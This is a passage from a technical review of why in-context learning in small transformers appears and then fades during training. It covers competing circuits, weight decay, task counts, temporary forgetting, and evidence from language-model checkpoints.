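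$$\mathcal{L} = \big((1-abc)^2 + \mu\big)\,(1-dbc)^2 + \alpha\, a^2 d^2$$

In-context learning needs *a*, *b* and *c*, while the hybrid strategy needs *d*, *b* and *c*. Here *b* and *c* represent the second layer, and *a* and *d* represent the two roles of the first layer. The last term penalizes having both roles at once. The constant μ makes the hybrid strategy slightly better in the long run. With μ and α both set to 0.1, as in the simulations, the loss is 0.1 after learning only the in-context solution and zero after learning only the hybrid strategy.

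Learning *a*, *b* and *c* first helps the hybrid strategy by training *b* and *c*. But it reduces the factor in front of the hybrid strategy's error from 1.1 to 0.1, so the gradient *d* receives from that term is one eleventh as large. This is the indirect competition in Nguyen and Reddy's theory. As *d* slowly grows, the penalty pushes *a* back to zero and in-context learning disappears.

The simulations used vectors, with 20 components for *a*, *b* and *c* and 160 for *d*, which makes *d* slower to learn. They reproduced the rise and fall of in-context learning, along with a brief setback for the hybrid strategy when in-context learning was nearly complete. Singh and colleagues then found a similar setback in the transformer's loss, a modest success for a model they had designed to reproduce the main effect. The model shows that its assumptions are enough to produce transience, but Singh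 and colleagues did not derive it from the transformer's equations.

### Making in-context learning last

If μ is zero, in-context learning alone removes all the loss and nothing drives the network to replace it. Singh and colleagues therefore looked for what makes the hybrid strategy better in the real task. The hybrid strategy compares the query with a fixed label, whereas in-context learning compares it with another drawing of the same character, and those drawings vary. When they removed this disadvantage by making the matching context image identical to the query, in-context learning persisted.

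They repeated the experiment with 12-layer transformers that had feedforward layers and saw eight labeled images per sequence. In-context learning showed no sign of decline when three of those images were identical to the query, but it had begun to fade by the end of training when none were. So the effect extends to a larger network, at least for the length of these runs.

The result also fits Nguyen and Reddy's experiment, in which the context always contained an exact copy of the target and copying faded only when they put extra weight decay on the attention head. However, the result does not show whether circuits share parts, because two separate circuits would also stop competing once the faster one had removed all the error.

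### Tests that tell the accounts apart

Interventions during training are more informative:

| Intervention | Prediction if circuits are separate | Prediction if they share parts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make memorization impossible | Generalization comes sooner | Generalization may come later | Much later (Singh and colleagues) |
| Freeze a memorizing network's second layer and train the rest to generalize | No particular benefit | Faster generalization | Much faster (Singh and colleagues) |
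| Block generalization throughout training | Faster memorization | Faster or slower, depending on the balance of help and competition | Little change (Singh and colleagues) |
| Slow a part that only generalization needs | Higher task-count threshold | Higher task-count threshold | About double (Gibson and colleagues) |
| Keep only one circuit after training | It still works | It works only if the shared parts remain | Each works alone (Musat and colleagues) |

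The first two results are hard to explain if the two solutions use separate circuits. The third is less decisive, because the help and competition that the block removed could have canceled each other out.

Removing a circuit after training can also have a different effect from removing it before training. Singh and colleagues found three first-layer heads that in-context learning depended on, and removing them from the trained network reduced its performance to chance. When they retrained the network from the same starting weights with those heads switched off throughout, in-context learning still appeared, only slightly later, using other heads. So even when an ablation shows that a trained network relies on certain heads, the network might have learned the task without them.

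In the Markov-chain experiments by Gibson and colleagues, the induction head and the circuit for memorizing from transitions share part of the first layer and differ in the second, the reverse of what Singh and colleagues found. But Gibson and colleagues slowed learning in a part that the induction head's rival at the first threshold does not use, so a theory of separate circuits can explain their result. Slowing the same part during the later return to memorization would test sharing, since both competing circuits would then depend on it.

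Gibson and colleagues also blocked the induction head by forcing the second layer to attend evenly to the whole sequence. If the network's internal vectors had about 100 components, it still showed all four strategies as the researchers varied K and training time. So one mechanism can do both jobs in a full transformer as well as in their minimal model. Turnbull and Simon's kernel regression also does both, and it has no circuits.

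Solutions that share part of the network do not always cooperate, either. Musat and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer that could build an induction head from any two of its layers. The two versions that used the first layer in the same way cooperated, and no sharp boundary separated the starting weights that led to each. The third version used the same layers for different purposes, and sharp boundaries separated its starting weights from those of the other two.

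### From one layer to larger models

Much of the disagreement may come from whether an item and its label share a token. In Nguyen and Reddy's experiment they do, so one attention layer is enough to copy, and there is no earlier layer for the two solutions to compete for. Singh and colleagues put images and labels in separate tokens, so a first layer has to connect each label to its image before a later layer can copy. Their one-layer network therefore never learned to copy, though it did learn the hybrid strategy. The conflict over the first layer can arise only in networks with at least two layers.

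Feedforward layers also matter because they give the network a separate place to memorize. Adding them to the two-layer network didn't change the main pattern, but with 1,600 classes of five images each, the network did much more pure recall. With 12,800 classes of five images, in-context learning faded and then returned. Singh and colleagues traced the shared second layer only in attention-only networks, so their 12-layer result extends the finding about persistence but not the one about sharing.

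*Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes another hybrid in a two-layer network that has to infer a task from examples. The network first ignored the context. It then combined the labels in the context with information in its weights, reaching about 75% accuracy, and finally used whole examples and reached 100%. This hybrid was a step towards full in-context learning, whereas the one in Singh and colleagues' network was the final strategy.

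Early work on language models suggested that the two solutions use separate parts of the network. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) identified "memory heads," which retrieve remembered facts, and "context heads," which retrieve facts from the prompt. But according to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Li and colleagues later found that heads can switch between these roles when the conflict between prompt and memory changes slightly. A head's role in one prompt is therefore weak evidence that it belongs to a dedicated circuit.

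Two other studies compare recognizing a known task with learning from the examples. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the heads for recognizing a task sit deeper in the network and attend more to the examples' labels, although they overlap with the strongest induction heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared 12 language models and followed heads through training in some of them. They found that many heads that ended up encoding the task as a whole had started as induction heads. They suggest that the simpler mechanism helps the network learn the more complex one. This would be the reverse of the cooperation in Singh and colleagues' case, where the later strategy helps the earlier one.

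*Reason to Rote* (2025) reports the most direct test of sharing in language models. It examined models that had memorized wrong labels in their training data but could still solve new problems correctly. The connections that mattered for generalizing appeared to be a subset of those that mattered for memorizing, which suggests that the models memorized exceptions by building on the general method. However, a memorized exception to a rule differs from a stored task that competes with the rule, and two computations can use the same connection for different purposes. Swapping or freezing the shared parts during training, as Singh and colleagues did, would show whether learning one ability helps the other.

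## Whether memorization returns later in training

A network that has learned the general method may lose it if training continues for long enough. In regression, this is easy to explain, because memorizing the training tasks lowers the loss. Some networks also lose the general method in classification tasks where the context always contains the answer. This is harder to explain, because the method is already right on every training sequence.

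### The first report

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) made transience a research topic with *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, in which they trained a transformer up to a hundred times longer than an earlier experiment had. They used 1,600 classes of handwritten characters with 20 images each. Each training sequence contained eight labeled images and a ninth to classify. Three of the eight came from the same class as the ninth, three from another class, and one each from two further classes. Every class kept its label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the context or remember it.

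The researchers tested copying by labeling two classes 0 and 1 at random, and memory by leaving the class of the ninth image out of the context.

The network had 12 layers and trained for up to 50 million steps of 32 sequences each. In 2022, Stephanie Chan and colleagues had stopped the same experiment after 500,000 steps, before accuracy on the copying test peaked. In the longer runs, that accuracy peaked and then declined until the network had lost the ability to copy, while the training loss kept falling and accuracy on the memory test slowly rose. The network was trained on at most 1.6 billion of more than 10²⁷ possible sequences, so repeated sequences cannot explain the change.

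In 2023, Singh and colleagues described this as in-weights learning replacing in-context learning. In their later experiments on a smaller network, however, the final strategy was mostly a hybrid in which the network picks the remembered label from among those in the context. There was already some sign of this in the 2023 experiments, where networks did better on the memory test when the correct label appeared somewhere in the context, even next to the wrong image.

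### What speeds up or delays the decline

Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with different networks and data:

| Change | Effect on learning to copy | Effect on the later decline |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No clear trend | About as fast |
| Wider network | Higher peak accuracy | Slower |
| More images per class (10 to 20) | Higher peak accuracy | Faster |
| More classes | Higher peak accuracy | Slower |
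| Moderately skewed class frequencies | Much later peak | Slower |
| Extremely skewed class frequencies | Never learned | None to observe |
| Moderate weight decay on all weights | Still learned | None during the run |

The number of classes mattered more than the amount of data. A pool of 12,800 classes with 20 images each contains as many images as one of 1,600 classes with 160 each, but the network trained on more classes copied better and lost that ability more slowly. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because each class appears less often. This fits other experiments in which training on more tasks slowed memorization.

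The result for width is harder to interpret, because a wider network can store more and so might be expected to return to memorizing sooner, as Park and colleagues' wider Markov-chain networks seemed to do. Singh and colleagues suspected that the two strategies compete for space in the residual stream, and that a wider stream reduces the competition. To check whether wider networks were simply better at copying, they trained networks on sequences that only one strategy could solve. Extra width consistently helped memorizing but not copying. This supports their explanation but doesn't show where in the network the competition takes place.

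They also replaced the images with word vectors from LLaMA, a family of language models, grouped into 3,200 classes of five similar words. With some starting weights, the network never learned to copy on these data. When it did, the ability always faded, and sooner than with images.

How soon a decline becomes visible depends on the test. In a shorter experiment with 12,800 classes and a fixed image encoder, accuracy on the usual copying test did not decline. But when the researchers swapped the labels of two familiar classes, so that the labels in the context contradicted the ones the network had memorized, accuracy rose above one half and then clearly fell. A network can therefore begin to favor memorized labels while still copying well on a test where no memorized label competes with the correct answer.

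### Why copying can fade when it is enough

A network that classifies every training sequence correctly can still lower its log loss by becoming more confident in its answers. If copying produces slightly less confident answers than memory does, training will continue to favor memory. Singh and colleagues proposed in 2023 that attention never matches the query to its context perfectly. In later experiments, they made a context image identical to the query, and copying lasted. This is good evidence that differences between drawings of the same character were a large part of why copying had faded.

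Nguyen and Reddy found transience even though their contexts always contained an exact copy of the target. They explain it by weight decay. Once the attention head in their minimal model has learned to copy, it gives nearly all its attention to the right item and adds a score of about *w* in favor of the correct label. The loss is then approximately

$$\mathcal{L} \approx c_3\, e^{-w}, \qquad c_3 = \big\langle e^{-\phi} \big\rangle$$

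As before, φ is the feedforward network's own score for the correct label, and the brackets denote an average over the K items. The quantity c₃ is about 1 when the feedforward network has memorized nothing, and it falls towards 0 as the network memorizes.

The factor e^(−*w*) also shrinks the gradient that reaches the feedforward network, so memorization continues, but extremely slowly. An item that the network has not memorized produces a gradient about 75 times smaller at *w* = 5 than it did before the head learned to copy, and about 11,000 times smaller at *w* = 10.

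Without weight decay, *w* grows at the rate c₃e^(−*w*), which is always positive. The head gains confidence more and more slowly but never loses any, so copying lasts. Nguyen and Reddy then add a penalty of λ*w*²/2 on the head's weight, which changes the equation to

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = c_3\, e^{-w} - \lambda w$$

The two terms balance when *w*e^*w* = c₃/λ. The solution is

$$w = W\!\left(\frac{c_3}{\lambda}\right)$$

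where *W* is the Lambert function, the inverse of *x*e^*x*. It increases with its argument, so *w* falls as the feedforward network memorizes and c₃ shrinks. The table shows this for λ = 0.001, the strength Nguyen and Reddy used when they simulated transience in the minimal model. The last column gives the probability of the correct label for a new item if only the attention head contributes.

| c₃ | c₃/λ | *w* | Probability of the correct label |
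|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.25 | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 3.39 | 96.7% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.75 | 85.1% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.57 | 63.8% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 52.3% |

Copying fades when c₃ falls to about λ, and is almost gone when c₃ is far below λ. In a full network, performance on new items would drop even earlier than in the table, because the feedforward network also produces a score for items it has never seen, and that score is as likely to favor the wrong label as the right one.

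Weight decay has two effects here. It keeps *w* from growing, which leaves some error for the feedforward network to learn from, and it shrinks *w* once memory makes the head less necessary. A simplified calculation shows how this affects the timing. Suppose every item has the same score φ, which grows at a rate of *k*e^(−φ−*w*), where *k* is small because each item appears rarely. As long as the head stays near its balance point, e^(−φ−*w*) equals λ*w*, so φ grows at a rate of *k*λ*w*. The time until *w* has fallen from its first balance value *w*₀ to 1 is then

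$$t_{\text{fade}} = \frac{1}{k\lambda}\left(\ln w_0 + 1 - \frac{1}{w_0}\right)$$

This is about 2,500/*k* for λ = 0.001 and 28,000/*k* for λ = 0.0001. Reducing weight decay tenfold makes copying last about 11 times longer, and without weight decay it lasts forever.

Nguyen and Reddy varied the strength of weight decay on the attention layer of their full transformer and recorded when accuracy on new items fell to 90% after first reaching 99%. Accuracy fell sooner with stronger decay. With very weak decay, the network was still copying when training ended, and with very strong decay, it never learned to copy.

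### Which weights the penalty falls on

In Nguyen and Reddy's transformer, copying faded only when they penalized the attention weights more heavily than the feedforward weights. This makes sense because the head needs only a few strong weights to copy any item, while the feedforward network has to store K separate labels. An equal penalty would probably fall more heavily on memorization.

In 2023, Singh and colleagues found that copying lasted when they applied moderate weight decay to the whole network, while the ability to remember labels appeared briefly and then faded. They concluded that copying requires smaller weights overall than remembering labels does. Copying still faded when they applied weight decay only to the attention layers, but it faded less when they applied it only to the feedforward layers or only to the image encoder. Too much weight decay on the whole network made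 copying fade again, but memory for labels did not improve, so the network was probably losing the ability to do the task.

However, copying in these networks also faded without weight decay, which cannot happen in Nguyen and Reddy's minimal model. They suggest that a penalty on a complex network affects several circuits at once, since an attention head's output may pass through feedforward layers before affecting the prediction. That could explain odd effects of a penalty, but not transience without one. The variation among the drawings is a better explanation, because it gives memory an advantage that an exact copy removes. Weight decay is therefore one possible cause of transience, but it can also prevent transience.

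### When memorizing predicts better

The example with two training coins shows why memorization can return on other tasks without such a cause. After 3 heads in 4 tosses, the generalizing solution's average log loss on the next toss is 0.023 higher than the memorizing solution's. Greater confidence or precision cannot remove this gap, because the generalizing solution has no information about which coins are in the pool.

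The same can happen in classification. In some of their 2022 experiments, Stephanie Chan and colleagues included training sequences whose context did not contain the query's class. Copying a label from the context cannot help on those sequences, and in-context learning faded within their much shorter runs. Singh and colleagues point out that this is expected, since the network has to remember labels to solve the whole training task.

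In regression, Panwar and colleagues saw the return to memorizing before Carroll and colleagues studied it in detail. Panwar and colleagues suggested that networks start with ridge regression because it is simpler. Carroll and colleagues' trade-off is between this simplicity and the lower loss of memorizing.

All the accounts therefore allow for temporary generalization, but they disagree about what happens when K is large:

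| Account | Few tasks | Intermediate number | Many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race between circuits | The network memorizes first | It generalizes first, then memorizes slowly if that still lowers the loss | The same, with slower memorization, unless capacity runs out |
| Race with a capacity limit | The network memorizes first | It generalizes temporarily | It generalizes permanently |
| Loss against complexity | Memorizing wins almost at once | It generalizes temporarily | It generalizes temporarily, but for a very long time |
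| One solution, simple to complex | Even a small pool can allow a temporary general phase | It generalizes temporarily | It generalizes temporarily, for longer the more Gaussian the pool is |

With few tasks, the clearest disagreement is over what role the contents of the task pool play. Only Turnbull and Simon's theory gives them a specific role, and their results with a four-task pool and their experiments with cumulants support it.

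Gibson and colleagues estimate that their networks would never return to memorizing when trained on more than roughly 5,000 to 7,000 chains. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the delay before memorization returns grows faster than linearly with K but is always finite. Because every training run is finite, a network that still generalizes at the end of one is compatible with both claims.

The trends at the end of such runs are more informative, but they come from different ranges of K. In regression, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorizing with at most 512 tasks, while Raventós and colleagues saw the opposite trend with at least 32,768. Both results can be right if memorization returns only below some threshold between those numbers. If there is no such threshold, Raventós and colleagues' networks must still have been improving at the general method and would have returned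 to memorizing much later. This is hard to rule out because their learning rate was falling.

A long run with a constant learning rate and more than 32,768 tasks would be a better test, especially if the training loss were compared with the loss of ideal ridge regression. A training loss below that level would reveal some memorization before performance on new tasks got noticeably worse. But even this test could not show that memorization would never return.

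At extremely large K, the disagreement no longer matters, because a network that memorized a pool that large would also do well on new tasks.

### Other tasks with the same pattern

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, reproduced all three outcomes in one simple experiment. Each context contains 30 labeled points on a sphere, and the network has to use them to classify another point. There are five classes, each with a hidden reference point, and every point belongs to the class of the nearest one. A task is one set of five reference points, so K is the number of sets used in training.

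The network had one attention layer followed by a feedforward network. With two training tasks, it memorized immediately. With 4, 8 or 16 tasks, it first became good at new tasks and then gradually lost the ability. With 512 or 2,048 tasks, the ability lasted much longer. In the run with 16 tasks, accuracy on the training tasks kept rising while accuracy on new ones fell.

Memorizing has an advantage here, even though these are classification tasks. The 30 examples show only roughly where one class ends and the next begins, but a network that identifies the task as one of the 16 it has stored can use the exact boundaries. The resulting fall in loss is enough to explain the change, as it is in regression.

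Dragutinović and colleagues also looked for the change in the attention weights. In related networks trained on endless new tasks, they had found that attention usually takes a weighted vote of the labeled points, with nearby points counting more. Two numbers describe this method: how quickly a vote loses weight with distance, and how confident the final answer is. They play much the same roles as β and *w* in Nguyen and Reddy's model. The weights of the 16-task network resembled this method, with some noise, when accuracy on new tasks peaked, but no longer did by the end of training. The researchers could not work out what the final weights computed, partly because the feedforward network further processes attention's output.

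In modular arithmetic, networks can learn in a different order. The tasks in *Learning to grok* (2024) have the form *z* = *ax* + *by* modulo a number *p*, with a different pair (*a*, *b*) for each task. For example, if *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and *p* = 7, the inputs *x* = 4 and *y* = 5 give 23, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, so *z* = 2. The network has to infer the rule from examples. It first learns to solve the training tasks. If there are enough of them, it later learns to solve new tasks by combining what it has learned.

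This order is more like grokking than like the regression experiments. Carroll and colleagues nevertheless list the paper among examples of structure that appears during training and later disappears. A network can therefore change strategy more than once during training, and a test at a single point may detect any one of those strategies.

### Preserving both abilities

Stopping training early can preserve a general method, but the network must be tested for it during training, because the training loss does not show when the method is being lost. Weight decay removes the need to stop early, but in Singh and colleagues' experiments it left the network with little or no memory for labels. In *Dual Process Learning* (2024), Anand, Lepori and colleagues looked for a way to keep both the general method and the memory for labels.

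They trained a small language model on short sequences such as "dog is happy", each followed by one of its words as a query. The correct output depends on whether the query is a noun or an adjective. For the query "dog", the correct output is "happy dog dog". The network can memorize which words are nouns, or it can infer this from the sentence, because an adjective always comes directly after "is". One word in ten could be either, and for those words the network could only answer reliably by using the sentence.

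Anand and colleagues tested whether the network could do this with words it had never seen. They replaced the embeddings of the noun and the adjective (the learned vectors that represent tokens in a language model) with random ones. Accuracy rose early in training and then fell to zero, regardless of how they set the frequencies of the different words. In most cases the network could still use the sentence for familiar words but had lost the ability to use it for new ones. Increasing weight decay tenfold made little or no difference.

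Changes in the embeddings may explain this. During training, the embeddings of nouns and adjectives moved into separate groups, far from where they had started. The model lost its ability to handle random embeddings at the same time as these groups formed. The later layers had probably adapted to inputs that already carried the answer. If so, the model fails on a new word partly because the word's embedding is unlike any these layers now receive, even if they still contain a method for using the sentence.

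The remedy builds on active forgetting, a technique that resets all the embeddings to random values at regular intervals. With a reset every 1,000 steps, the network learned to handle unseen words almost perfectly but retained no information about common ones. Each reset in effect gives the network a new vocabulary, so the technique works much like increasing K.

Anand and colleagues then stopped the resets partway through training, a procedure they call temporary forgetting. The network went on to memorize common words while still inferring the roles of rare and unseen ones from the sentence. If the resets stopped too soon, the network kept this ability only sometimes. Temporary forgetting also worked in a four-layer transformer on a labeling task similar to the one Singh and colleagues had used. These results show that a network can memorize common items without losing its ability to infer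 from context. They do not explain why the ability lasts after the resets stop, and the researchers had to search for suitable settings.

### Evidence from language models

Singh and colleagues did not train any language models, but they warned in 2023 that such models might lose in-context learning without their developers noticing. Their main concern was overtraining, which means training a small model on more data than would be most efficient, so that it is capable but needs little compute to run. They suggested that nobody had reported such a loss because language has a huge number of different words with very unequal frequencies. In their experiments, more classes and moderately unequal class frequencies each delayed the decline of in-context learning.

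There is still little direct evidence from pretraining on whether memorization returns, and it is inconclusive. The 2025 and 2026 studies of transience by Singh, Carroll, Wurgaft, Gibson, Turnbull and their colleagues all use small networks and artificial tasks. The most relevant measurements on language models come from Anand and colleagues, who tested checkpoints from different points in pretraining.

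They began with three of the MultiBERTs, which are reproductions of the language model BERT. On sentences such as "The dog is happy", they used a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal vectors whether a word was a noun or an adjective. When both words had random embeddings, the classifier did well early in pretraining but no better than chance by the end. For real words, the classifier at first did much better with vectors from a middle layer than with the embeddings alone. This advantage shrank over time, and faster for common words than for rare ones.

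The shrinking advantage is weak evidence of lost in-context learning. If the embedding of "dog" already identifies it as a noun, the rest of the sentence adds no information, so the advantage would shrink even if the model could still use context. A test with swapped words is more informative. In "The happy is dog", the position of "happy" suggests a noun, but its usual role suggests an adjective. Later versions of the models increasingly followed the usual role. Their preference did change, but the change helps with ordinary text, where words rarely swap roles.

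Anand and colleagues also tested Pythia-1.4B, a text-generating language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They gave it syllogisms of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", and compared the probabilities of Z and Y as the next word. When the terms were letters, the model improved throughout pretraining and became almost perfect. When they replaced X with an unseen token, accuracy rose early and then fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

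The model therefore became better at using its context in general while losing the ability to do so with unfamiliar tokens. This loss is much narrower than the one in Singh and colleagues' image experiment, where the network could no longer use new labels even for familiar characters. It also involves only one kind of question in one model.

The narrower loss seems to be reversible. GPT-2 large answered only 2% of the syllogisms with an unseen token correctly. Anand and colleagues trained it for another 2,000 steps on Wikipedia text. At each step, they replaced the embeddings of about 10% of the tokens with random ones, and they restored the original embeddings afterwards. Accuracy on syllogisms with an unseen token rose to 93%, while accuracy on ordinary syllogisms stayed almost the same. The same training without random embeddings did not help. Since the extra training did not specifically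 teach syllogisms, the model had probably kept the ability to reason from the context and only had to learn to apply it to unfamiliar vectors.
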